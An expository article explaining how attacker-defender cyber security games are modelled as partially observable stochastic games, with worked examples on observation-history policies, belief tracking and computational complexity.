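# Attacker-defender cyber games as partially observable stochastic games with observation-history policies

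## How does a partially observable stochastic game describe a cyber attack?

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act on a shared system over time, each seeing only part of it. In computer security, the system is a network, and the players are usually an attacker, who wants to take over machines, and a defender, who wants to keep the machines working and the attacker out. The defender cannot directly see which machines the attacker controls. The attacker usually starts out knowing little about the network's structure and may not know what the defender's monitoring has detected.

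A player with unlimited computing power could track the probability of every state the network might be in and act on those probabilities. Nobody can do this exactly for realistic networks, so many models have each player act on a record of its own observations instead, usually a shortened one. How much this worsens a player's decisions depends on the game, especially on what each player can observe.

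Shapley introduced stochastic games in which the players see everything in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Kuhn worked on games with hidden information in the same year. The hidden-state version of stochastic games reached artificial intelligence in 2004, when Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein gave an exact method for it in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. Their method builds long plans out of shorter ones.

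### Hiding the state

In Shapley's stochastic games, every player sees the state, which is the full true condition of the system at the current step. For a network, the state would include every machine's software, its weaknesses, and whether the attacker controls it. At each step the players choose their actions simultaneously. Those actions and chance determine the next state, each player collects a reward, and the next step begins. A defender in such a game always knows whether there has been a break-in and only has to decide whether cleaning up is worth the trouble.

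A POSG keeps all of this, but the players no longer see the state directly. After each step, each player gets its own observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty*, which uses the name "partially observable Markov game" for the same model, shows that the fully visible game is the special case in which every observation is the state itself. A POSG with only one player is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker facing a hidden state.

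Much of the work on automated cyber defence uses a one-player model. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, reports that training environments have so far converged on a defender facing adversaries with fixed strategies. The attacker is then part of the environment. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, calls the assumption of a fixed strategy unrealistic, because attackers change their methods in response to what the defender does. This is the main reason to model the attacker as a second player, although doing so takes much more computation.

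### The elements of the game

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) write a POSG as a list of seven items, ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩, in the symposium version of *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

The set of players, I, consists of the attacker and the defender. A real intrusion may involve several parties, but modeling one attacker is usually enough.

S is the set of states, and b₀ gives the probability of starting in each of them. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a network game in which a state covers the configuration and vulnerabilities of every host, along with the attacker's compromises and privileges. Coarser states are also common. In the network-segmentation game in *CSLE* (2026), a paper on a platform for automated security management, the state has two flags per machine,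 which record whether the attacker has discovered it and whether the attacker has compromised it.

Aᵢ is the set of actions available to player i, and a joint action **a** consists of one action from each player. In *CyGym*, a network defence simulator (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), the attacker can probe for information or use an exploit to try to take over a machine. The defender's actions include running a detector, resetting a machine to an earlier saved state, changing its software and cutting a connection. Either player may also do nothing.

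Oᵢ is the set of observations that player i might receive. P ties everything together: P(s′, **o** | s, **a**) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′ and produces the observations **o**, one for each player. It often helps to split this into two factors, as Chang, Erera and White (2014), in *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games*, do:

P(s′, **o** | s, **a**) = P(s′ | s, **a**) × P(**o** | s′, s, **a**)

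The first factor contains the transition probabilities, such as the chance that an exploit works on a machine with the weakness it targets. The second contains the observation probabilities, including the chance that a detector misses a break-in or raises a false alarm.

Finally, Rᵢ(s, **a**) is the reward to player i for a step that begins in state s with joint action **a**. Players care about their total reward, so the model also needs a rule for adding rewards across steps. One rule ends play after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The other lets play continue and multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, losing a machine ten steps from now counts about a third as much as losing one now.

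### What each side sees

In network models, the defender usually knows how its machines are set up and the attacker knows which ones it has broken into. In CyGym, the defender sees the operating system, applications and user accounts of every device in its organisation. It has to take steps to find out whether a device is compromised, and even then it gets only an alert from an anomaly detector, which can be wrong. The attacker sees which devices it has compromised and learns about others only by probing them from one of those. Each successful probe reveals some features of the target, such as an open port.

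The defender can see much less than this. Hicks and colleagues describe a typical training environment in which the defender receives one bit per host, indicating whether monitoring has detected a compromise. Any observation has to summarize the state drastically, since a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of it.

Modellers disagree more about what the attacker can observe. Hammar assumes the attacker sees the whole network, including the defender's alerts and past actions. One argument for this is that it fits insiders, and Hammar cites the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Another is that defenders generally do not know what an attacker knows, so Hammar plans for the worst case. Chang and colleagues, whose attacker tries to poison a liquid-egg plant, treat the two sides more symmetrically. Each side knows its own condition exactly and gets a noisy signal of the other's. Neither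 assumption is right for all attacks, and a defence that is optimal under one can be needlessly cautious or leave the defender badly exposed under the other.

### Zero-sum and general-sum payoffs

A game is zero-sum if one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, and general-sum if the two reward functions need not be related in this way. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, treat cyber defence as general-sum because the attacker and defender value the same outcome differently.

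A company that suffers a breach pays legal fees and loses reputation and working time. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that the non-monetary losses do not directly benefit the attacker. In CyGym, the defender earns value from the computing jobs its network completes. A reset can wipe out finished jobs, which hurts the defender and earns the attacker nothing.

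Zero-sum models are used partly for convenience. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, whereas a general-sum game can have several with different payoffs, so the modeller must decide which to expect. Hammar also argues that a defender who does not know what the attacker wants can sensibly assume it is the opposite of what the defender wants, and that some attackers do aim at maximal harm, as in the NotPetya attack of 2017. The choice is more a modelling decision than a fact about networks. Lanier and Vorobeychik, for example, used general-sum payoffs in their 2025 simulator paper and zero-sum payoffs in their 2026 one.

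### One server, three steps

The smallest network that still shows the difficulty has a single server, which is either clean or compromised and starts clean. At each step, the attacker tries to break in or waits, and the defender resets the server or waits. An attempt on a clean server succeeds with probability 0.2, and an attempt on a compromised server changes nothing. A reset makes the server clean. When both players act in the same step, the attacker's move takes effect first, as in CyGym, so a reset also undoes a break-in from that step.

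After the moves, an alert appears with probability 0.5 if the server is now compromised and 0.1 if it is clean. The 0.1 represents false alarms, which ordinary users often set off. The defender sees only whether there was an alert. The attacker sees whether it holds the server but does not see alerts.

The defender loses 1 for every step that ends with the server compromised and 2 for every reset, and the attacker gains the same amounts. The formal definition bases rewards on the state at the start of the step, so it needs the average loss, which is 0.2 when the attacker tries to break into a clean server and the defender waits. The defender must not see these losses during play, because a loss of 1 would reveal the break-in. Since the game is zero-sum, the attacker gains when the defender resets a clean server, though few real intruders would care about that.

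Suppose the attacker tries whenever it does not hold the server, and the defender resets after an alert and otherwise waits. Three steps of play could go as follows.

In step 1 the defender has seen nothing and waits. The attacker tries to compromise the server and succeeds, which happens one time in five. No alert appears, which happens half the time, so the defender loses 1 without knowing it.

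In step 2 the attacker waits because it already has what it wants. The defender still has no alert, so it waits too and loses another 1. This time an alert appears.

In step 3 the defender resets the server and loses 2. The server is now clean, no alert follows, and the attacker observes that its foothold is gone. In total, the defender has lost 4 and the attacker has gained 4.

What the defender has on record is quiet, alert, quiet. Two other courses of events leave exactly the same record:

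| What happened | Defender's loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at step 1, silent at first, reset at step 3 | 4 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Failed try at step 1, break-in at step 2, reset at step 3 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.065 |
| Failed tries at steps 1 and 2, false alarm, reset at step 3 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.052 |

In just under a third of the plays with this record, the defender incurred the penalty for a reset because of a false alarm. It could not have distinguished those plays from the others using its observations.

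### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Whether resetting after every alert is a good defense depends on the alternatives and on the opponent. A best response is a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on what a player has seen so far) that gives the player the highest expected reward against one fixed strategy of the opponent. If the opponent changes strategy, the best response may change too.

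A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Both ideas can be checked in the three-step game. If the attacker tries at every step and the defender never resets, the probability that the server is compromised is 0.2 at the end of step 1, 0.36 at the end of step 2 and 0.488 at the end of step 3, so the defender loses 1.048 on average. Against the same attacker, a defender who resets after each alert does worse, losing about 1.457 on average.

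Resetting never helps the defender in so short a game. A reset costs 2, and at step 3 it saves at most 1. At step 2, even a defender who knew that the attacker held the server would save only 1.8, with 1 coming from step 2 and 0.8 from step 3, because the attacker tries again and gets back in one time in five. A reset at step 1 saves 0.488 on average. Never resetting is therefore a best response to an attacker who always tries. Always trying is also a best response to a defender who never resets, since waiting can only delay the break-in, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

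Small changes to the horizon or the rewards can overturn this result. With three steps left instead of two, resetting a server known to be compromised avoids losses of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, which is more than the penalty for the reset. Hicks and colleagues give an example of typical rewards in which the defender receives −2 for a compromised host and −1 for a restore, so a single step of certain compromise is enough to justify the restore. When a reset can be worthwhile, the defender has to judge from the alerts how likely a break-in is, and Hammar identifies this inference as the source of difficulty in security response.

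Finding a best response against a fixed opponent is a one-player problem, but it can be harder for one side than the other. In *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025), the defender has to solve a POMDP, while the attacker solves an ordinary Markov decision process, which is easier because the attacker sees the state. By contrast, the attacker in the one-server example faces a POMDP when the defender reacts to alerts. It knows whether it holds the server but can't see the alerts, which determine whether a reset is coming.

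## What is a policy that maps observation histories to actions?

Policies differ in how much of the history they use. The defender of the single server could reset it after an alert and otherwise wait. This policy depends only on whether the last step produced an alert. A more careful defender might also consider how many alerts there have been, how far apart they came, and whether it has reset the server since the last one.

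### Two kinds of record

Number the decisions 1 to T. Before decision t, a player has taken t − 1 actions and received t − 1 observations. Its action-observation history is the full list, in order:

hₜ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The observation history contains only the observations, (o₁, …, oₜ₋₁). Both histories are empty at the first decision. In the three-step play above, the defender's action-observation history before step 3 is (wait, quiet, wait, alert), and its observation history is (quiet, alert).

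A history policy π maps each history the player could have to an action, or to a probability for each action, written π(a | hₜ). The definitions come from *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011), which studies teams, but they don't require the players to share a goal.

A policy on the full action-observation history is the most general kind. It can do anything a belief-based policy can, because it can compute the player's belief from that history, a model of the game, and an assumption about the opponent, then choose the same action. But the full history grows at every step, a problem that *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (2024) calls the "curse of history."

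A player loses information when it keeps less than the full history, whether by truncating it, summarizing it or leaving out its own actions. Cyber models usually do at least one of these. In CyGym, Lanier and Vorobeychik start from policies that act on beliefs, judge exact belief updating intractable, and use a finite history of observations instead. The approximation comes from limiting the history's length, and possibly from omitting the player's actions, rather than from using a history.

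### Why a player's own actions matter

A player who never randomises and has a full observation history doesn't need a record of its own actions, because it can work them out from its policy. For example, suppose a defender resets only after alerts and has observed (quiet, alert). It knows that it waited at step 1, when it had seen nothing, and again at step 2, because step 1 was quiet. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore define deterministic policies on observation histories alone, and *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) makes the same point.

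A player who randomises can't work out its past actions from its observations alone. Suppose the defender tosses a coin after each alert and resets the server on heads, while the attacker tries to break in at every step. The defender's observation history before step 3 is (alert, quiet). If the coin came up heads, the defender reset the server at step 2, and the server is certainly clean, because a reset also undoes a break-in from the same step. If the coin came up tails, the server is compromised with probability 0.50, by Bayes' rule. The observations are the same in both cases, so the defender also needs to know whether it reset the server. For this reason, Oliehoek and colleagues define randomised policies on the full action-observation history.

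This matters in practice because reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, often trains policies that randomise. Some simulators reduce the problem because the observation reveals the action. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) trains an attacker whose observation contains only the direct result of its last action, so a report on one host's operating system shows that the attacker has just scanned that host. An alert on the single server does not reveal what the defender did.

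Shortening the history can also prevent a player with a deterministic policy from recomputing its past actions from its observations. If a defender acts on only its last two observations, its previous action depended partly on an observation it no longer has.

### How many policies are there?

The server game has two observations and two actions. The defender has one observation history at step 1 (the empty one), two at step 2 and four at step 3, for a total of seven. With T decisions there are 2ᵀ − 1 histories, and a deterministic policy picks one of the two actions for each, so there are 2^(2ᵀ − 1) deterministic policies.

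Suppose instead that the defender acts only on the last two observations and uses the same rule at every step, which makes the policy stationary. There are seven contexts: no observation yet, one observation (two cases) and two observations (four cases). That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, however long the game lasts.

| Decisions | Observation histories | Deterministic policies on the full observation history | Stationary policies on the last two observations |
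|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | 128 |
| 10 | 1,023 | a number with 308 digits | 128 |

With three decisions, the history never exceeds two observations, so the two counts agree. With five decisions, remembering only the last two observations cuts the number of candidate policies from 2.1 billion to 128. That makes the search trivial, but the best policy may no longer be among them.

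Counting rules on action-observation histories would give larger numbers without adding any behaviour. At T = 3 there are 21 such histories and about 2.1 million deterministic rules, but these give only 128 different ways of playing, because many rules differ only at histories that the player's own choices rule out.

The attacker learns after each step whether it holds the server. It also has two observations and two actions, so its counts are the same. One way to solve the game is to write it as a matrix with a row for each defender policy and a column for each attacker policy. The matrix has 16,384 entries at T = 3 and more than 10¹⁸ at T = 5. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that this conversion makes a game doubly exponentially larger in general.

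With realistic observations, there are too many histories to list in a table. A defender who receives one bit for each of 13 hosts can get 8,192 different observations at a single step and about 550 billion different sequences over three steps. A usable policy therefore has to treat many histories alike.

A player with an incomplete record of its history can sometimes do better by letting its rule change with the step number or by randomising, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) show in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. In one example, the player receives no useful observations, and its best rule that stays the same at every step is to choose one of the two actions with a probability of about 0.39. Neither change helps a lone player who has the full history and uses it well.

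### Shortened records and how to update them

Sinha and Mahajan describe a general scheme that covers all the shortened records below. The player holds a summary z and chooses its action from z alone. After each step it computes the next summary from the old one, the action it took and the observation it received:

zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

z is the full history if φ appends the new items, and the belief if φ applies Bayes' rule. Other choices of φ keep less information and differ in what they discard.

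The simplest policy uses only the latest observation. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, train defenders for CAGE Challenge 2, a widely used simulated company network. Their model defines each player's full history, but the defender's policy takes only the current observation as input. How much information this discards depends on what the simulator puts into an observation, so "memoryless" can mean quite different things in two papers. In Potteiger and colleagues' model, the attacker's observation grows as the attacker discovers machines, so it serves as a running list of what the attacker has found. In the simulator that Simon and colleagues use, a scan result appears in only one observation, so a policy that takes only the current observation cannot use the result at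 later steps.

A finite window holds the last k observations, with or without the player's actions. Reinforcement learning researchers call this frame stacking because they first used it on video game frames. Simon and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 observations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a window can't capture long-range dependencies, since everything that happened before it is lost. A larger k keeps more of the history, but the policy's input grows in proportion to k.

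A modeller who knows what matters can summarise the history by hand. Simon and colleagues give their attacker a table with a row for each host and a column for each feature, such as "runs SSH". A 1 marks a feature the attacker has found. After each observation, every entry becomes the larger of its old and new values, so a discovery stays in the table for the rest of the episode. The policy receives both this table and the latest observation, because actions that reveal nothing new leave the table unchanged, which would make learning from the table alone harder.

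The table drops the order and timing of discoveries. It also doesn't record negative results, since a scan that finds no web server leaves the same 0 as no scan at all. This matters little for their problem, because a host's software never changes during an episode and no defender takes machines back. Against an active defender, the same rule would keep marking a machine as compromised after a reset. In the server game, it would reduce the defender's whole record to whether there has ever been an alert. A summary for a two-player game therefore needs a way to remove entries as well as add them.

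Potteiger and colleagues use a different hand-designed summary for their attacker. A tree of conditions tracks how far the attack has progressed, with stages for flooding several machines with traffic, moving from the user machines to the company servers, reaching the critical server and disrupting it. The policy receives the current observation and stage, but not how the attack reached that stage.

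A finite-state controller replaces the record with a small set of memory nodes. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a controller by its set of nodes N, a starting node n₀, a function δ that gives action probabilities for each node and observation, and a function η that gives the probabilities of the next node. For the server, two nodes could stand for "no alert since the last reset" and "one alert since the last reset". If an alert arrives in the first node, the defender waits and the controller moves to the second. If an alert arrives in the second, the defender resets the server and the controller returns to the first. The controller stays in its current node when there is no alert.

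This defender resets on every second alert, even if a hundred quiet steps pass between the two alerts. Its controller needs to store only one bit to do this, but a policy that sees only a finite window of recent observations can't do it in a long enough game. The controller discards everything that doesn't affect its current node, including how long ago the first alert came.

Controllers also make policies easy to evaluate. *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues, 2019) gives both defender and attacker a finite-state controller. Once both controllers are fixed, the system's state and the two current nodes form a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on where it is now. With the two-node defender above and an attacker who always tries to break in, the chain for the server has four states, and a modeller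 can compute the expected loss from it without listing any histories. The paper assumes that the defender knows how many nodes the attacker's controller has. Real attackers don't disclose this number, and a defence tuned to a small controller may fail against a larger one.

Recurrent neural networks work similarly, with a vector of numbers in place of the node. At each step the network combines the old vector with the new observation to produce the next vector, and a further layer turns the vector into action probabilities. Training sets the update rule, so nobody has to decide in advance what to keep, but it is hard to list what the network discards. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that recurrent policies are often effective but typically do not plan actions to gather information, because the network has no explicit measure of its uncertainty. A defender using such a policy might therefore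 scan healthy-looking machines too rarely. Simon and colleagues also test a transformer, a type of network that can look back at individual past observations instead of compressing them all into one vector.

### Training without a table of probabilities

A player can follow a history policy without numerical values for the transition and observation probabilities, P, which are needed to compute a belief. *Game Theory and Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber Defense Applications* (Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes planning, which starts from a complete specification of the system, from learning, in which players update their policies as they interact with the system. Simulators suit learning because they only have to produce one next state and one set of observations each time the players act.

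A short calculation shows why samples are enough. Write the policy as π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers, such as a neural network's weights. The probability of one complete run of the game is a product. Some factors are the player's own action probabilities, π_θ(aₜ | zₜ). All the others come from the starting state, the network's behaviour and the opponent's choices, and none of them contains θ as long as the opponent's strategy stays fixed. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the other factors become separate terms, and these vanish when one differentiates with respect to θ. For the expected total reward J this gives

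∇J(θ) = E[ G × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | zₜ) ]

where G is the total reward of a run. The transition probabilities are gone from the expression inside the brackets. The learner plays many runs, averages this quantity over them, and shifts θ in the direction it indicates, which makes the actions in high-reward runs more likely. The usual algorithm in this literature, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adds a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

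The simulator's designers still have to specify probabilities, such as each exploit's chance of success in CyGym. But nobody has to combine thousands of such rules into a table over all possible states of the network. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator still learns the wrong behavior.

Another convenience of training in simulation is that the training program has access to the true state. Potteiger and colleagues compute the defender's reward from the true history of the network, while the policy still receives only observations. The defender in the server game could train the same way, with its reward computed from losses that the policy can't observe.

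The method requires a great deal of play. Potteiger and colleagues train for 1.25 million steps (500 rounds of 25 episodes of 100 steps each), and Simon and colleagues allow up to 5 million steps in each trial of their parameter search. That many steps take little compute in a simulator but a long time on real machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a defender that trains on a testbed network and avoids this problem by learning an approximate model from a limited amount of real interaction. It then improves its policy on runs simulated in that model. The policy's input consists of two learned summaries, one of the condition of the hosts and one of the attacker's recent behaviour. The system infers the second summary from the defender's observations and actions.

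### Randomising once or at every step

A player with the full history does not need to randomise against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Sinha and Mahajan state this for the one-player case, where some deterministic history policy does at least as well as any randomised one. A defender may need to randomise against an attacker who adapts, because an attacker who can predict every reset can time its break-ins around them.

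A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it draws one deterministic policy before play begins and follows it to the end. With a behavioural strategy, it randomly chooses an action at each step, with probabilities that depend on its history.

Suppose the defender of the server tosses a single coin before step 1, then resets after every alert if it lands heads and never resets if it lands tails. This is a mixed strategy, and it makes the defender's choices correlated, so after two alerts in a row it has either reset both times or not at all. A defender who tosses a new coin after each alert might reset after the first alert and wait after the second.

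A behavioural strategy can reproduce the effect of the single coin toss if the defender remembers its own actions. The defender resets with probability ½ after its first alert and repeats that choice if another alert follows. An attacker could not distinguish this defender from one who tossed the coin at the start.

Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a finite game, every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets anything it has done or seen. Equivalent strategies give every possible course of play the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

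To convert a mixed strategy into action probabilities at a history h, we keep only the deterministic policies that would have chosen every action the player took in h. The probability of action a at h is the share of the remaining policies' total probability that belongs to those choosing a at h. In the coin example, both policies remain possible at the first alert, so the probability of a reset is ½. After an alert, a reset and another alert, only the heads policy fits, so the probability of a second reset is 1.

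The theorem is useful because methods for solving games produce both kinds of strategy. Some methods build a pool of policies and compute the probability of drawing each one, which gives a mixed strategy, while a neural network that outputs action probabilities at each step is a behavioural strategy. With complete action-observation histories, a modeller can translate one into the other without changing the game's outcome. This requires perfect recall, which a defender who acts on a window of recent observations does not have. Such a defender may be unable to repeat its first choice at the second alert, because the record no longer shows what that choice was.

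## Why is an exact belief about the network too costly to track?

A belief could replace the growing record kept by a player with perfect recall. It is a list of probabilities, one for each state the network might be in, and its length stays the same however long the game lasts. Using it requires updating the list after every step and finding the best action for every list that could arise. Updating takes a lot of computation because networks have so many states. Finding the best actions can be infeasible even in a game with few states.

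### Updating the belief

Write b(s) for the probability the player gives to state s. After the player takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over every state the network might have been in, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The transition probabilities here include the opponent's move, so the player needs an assumption about how the opponent behaves.

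Suppose the defender of the single server is sure it is clean, assumes the attacker always tries to break in, and waits. Before checking for an alert, the defender puts the probability of a compromise at 0.2. An alert raises this to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 0.56, and no alert lowers it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72) ≈ 0.12. The calculation involves four pairs of old and new states.

Twenty such machines have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, so the belief is a list of about a million numbers and takes up only eight megabytes. A naive update goes through every pair of an old state and a new state, which is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², pairs. At a billion pairs per second, updating the belief for one step of the game would take 18 minutes. Storing the transition probabilities for just one joint action would take nearly nine terabytes.

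A careful program is much faster because it skips most of those pairs, which have probability zero. If the attacker can take over at most one machine per step, then for a given defender action at most 21 states can follow any one state. The update then covers about 22 million pairs, which takes a fraction of a second, so a computer can track an exact belief over twenty machines with two conditions each. But each extra machine doubles the number of entries in the belief. With forty machines, the belief alone takes up nearly nine terabytes, and with a hundred it has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries, which no computer could store.

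Richer descriptions of each machine have the same effect. If a machine can be in m conditions, n machines have mⁿ states.

| What the player is unsure of, for each machine | Conditions per machine | States for 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or compromised | 2 | about 1 million |
| No access, user access or administrator access for the attacker | 3 | about 3.5 billion |
| Undiscovered, discovered, user access or administrator access | 4 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
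| The same four, and one of ten software configurations | 40 | about 1.1 × 10³² |

A player's belief only has to cover the features it doesn't know. A defender usually knows its own software, so it has fewer possibilities to track than the last row shows. An attacker that doesn't know the configurations at the start has 10²⁰ possibilities to consider before its first action.

### Why one probability per machine is not enough

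A player could avoid the long list by storing twenty probabilities, one per machine. This is exact only if the machines' conditions are independent given what the player has seen, which stops being true once an attacker uses one machine to reach another.

Take an office computer and a database that the attacker can reach only from the office computer. The attacker breaks into the office computer with probability 0.5 and, if that works, into the database with probability 0.5. Taken separately, the office computer is compromised with probability 0.5 and the database with probability 0.25. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives the wrong belief:

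| State | Exact probability | Probability if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Only the office computer compromised | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Only the database compromised | 0 | 0.125 |
| Both compromised | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Suppose a perfectly reliable alert now shows that the database is compromised. The office computer must be compromised too, so the defender should consider resetting both. A defender that tracks a separate probability for each machine still gives the office computer a 0.5 probability of being compromised. If it resets only the database, the attacker can come back through the office computer.

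Observations can make the states of different machines dependent even when the attacker doesn't spread. Suppose two machines are each compromised with probability 0.2, independently, and share a sensor that raises an alarm exactly when at least one of them is compromised. After an alarm, each is compromised with probability 0.56. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 0.20 that both are clean, when the true probability is 0. Some games have enough structure for a compact belief to remain exact, but a modeller has to establish this for each game.

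### Planning for every possible belief

Even on a single server, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so a belief-based policy has to cover infinitely many cases. With twenty machines, the space of beliefs has 1,048,575 dimensions. Restricting every probability to a multiple of 0.1 helps only in tiny networks, since it leaves 11 beliefs for one machine, 286 for two and 19,448 for three, but 3.3 million for four and 1.1 billion for five.

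Exact methods avoid such grids because the expected loss of any fixed plan is linear in the belief. Suppose the server game has three steps left, the attacker always tries to break in, and p is the probability that the server is already compromised. A defender who waits throughout loses 1.048 + 1.952p on average, while one who resets now and waits afterwards loses 2.56 whatever p is. The two lines cross at p ≈ 0.77, so the defender should reset only if p is above that value. The value function is the lower of the two lines at each p, which is the smallest expected loss the defender can achieve with that belief.

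With four steps left, the value function has three pieces. The defender should wait throughout if p is below about 0.26 and reset immediately if it is above about 0.65. Between those values, it should wait one step and reset if an alert appears.

More steps allow more plans. A plan consists of an action now and, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining steps. If there are N plans for the remaining steps, |A| actions and |O| observations, adding one more step gives |A| × N^|O| plans. For the server, these plans are the deterministic policies counted earlier. A solver can keep only the plans that are best for some belief. In the server game, this leaves 2 of the 128 plans with three steps left and 3 of the 32,768 with four, but in other games many more can remain.

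The number of possible observations matters most. The earlier defender, which gets one alert bit for each of 13 hosts and can wait or reset one host, has 14 one-step plans. A two-step plan must also choose a second action for each of the 8,192 possible observations, so the number of two-step plans has 9,391 digits. No solver could list them all and then discard the bad ones.

A player that knows its starting belief needs to plan only for the beliefs it can reach, so it doesn't need the whole value function. But each history can lead to a different belief, so in the 13-host example there could be 114,688 reachable beliefs after one step and 13 billion after two. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the belief summarises the space of histories but does not shrink it.

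Exact planning for two players requires tracking still more. *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) describes solvers that use an occupancy state, a probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' complete histories. The occupancy state's size grows exponentially with the horizon. In the one-server game, each player can have up to 262,144 action-observation histories before the tenth decision, so there can be up to 69 billion pairs.

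The experiments in the same paper used four benchmark games that are tiny by the standards of network security. One of the solvers, HSVI, which is designed to get within a chosen distance of the equilibrium value, ran out of time at a horizon of four steps on three of the games and seven steps on the fourth.

*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits the planner's joint choice of two decision rules into two consecutive choices, which reduces the complexity of a single planning update from exponential to polynomial. But the update still operates on occupancy states, which keep growing with the horizon.

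### What the complexity classes mean

Even with better algorithms, there are limits to how far this work can be reduced. Complexity theory describes these limits by how the work must grow, in the worst case, with the length of a problem's description. Work is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so it is one of the hardest problems in the class.

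| Class | What it takes to solve any problem in the class | A complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | One player who sees the state |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a solution, once someone has guessed it | A team whose members use only their latest observations |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | One player with a hidden state |
| EXP | Exponential time | Two-player zero-sum games run by a referee |
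| NEXP | Exponential time to check a solution, once someone has guessed it | A team whose members use their observation histories |
| NEXP^NP | As for NEXP, plus an oracle that answers NP questions in one step | Two competing teams |

Each class contains all those above it. Whether the results for games apply to a cyber model depends on their conditions. Most of them measure a problem's size by the length of tables that list every state. A network of twenty machines is already an enormous input by that measure, so the hardness in these theorems comes on top of the growth in the number of states. A shorter description does not avoid this difficulty, and Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007), in *Competition adds complexity*, note that it may even raise the complexity.

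### One player or one team

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a POMDP has a policy that earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps. The result requires a known model and a T smaller than the number of states. Without a limit on T, a short problem description could set T to 10³⁰, and even one history would be too long to write down.

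Polynomial memory is enough because a program can work through the histories one at a time, storing only the current one. There are exponentially many histories, so this takes exponential time. Researchers expect that no method runs in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that the problem is undecidable with an infinite horizon, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP, whether a policy reaches the target. Garrido-Merchán notes that even finding a policy within a given distance of the optimum is undecidable if the model doesn't discount future rewards.

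This matters less for cyber defence because most models either stop after a fixed number of steps or use discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after step 100 make up less than 0.003 per cent of the largest possible total. A planner can ignore them, which leaves a finite problem, though that problem may still be far too large to solve.

A defence may consist of several programs that guard different parts of a network and cannot share their alerts. If they have the same reward, the problem is a decentralised POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more players, again with a horizon smaller than the number of states.

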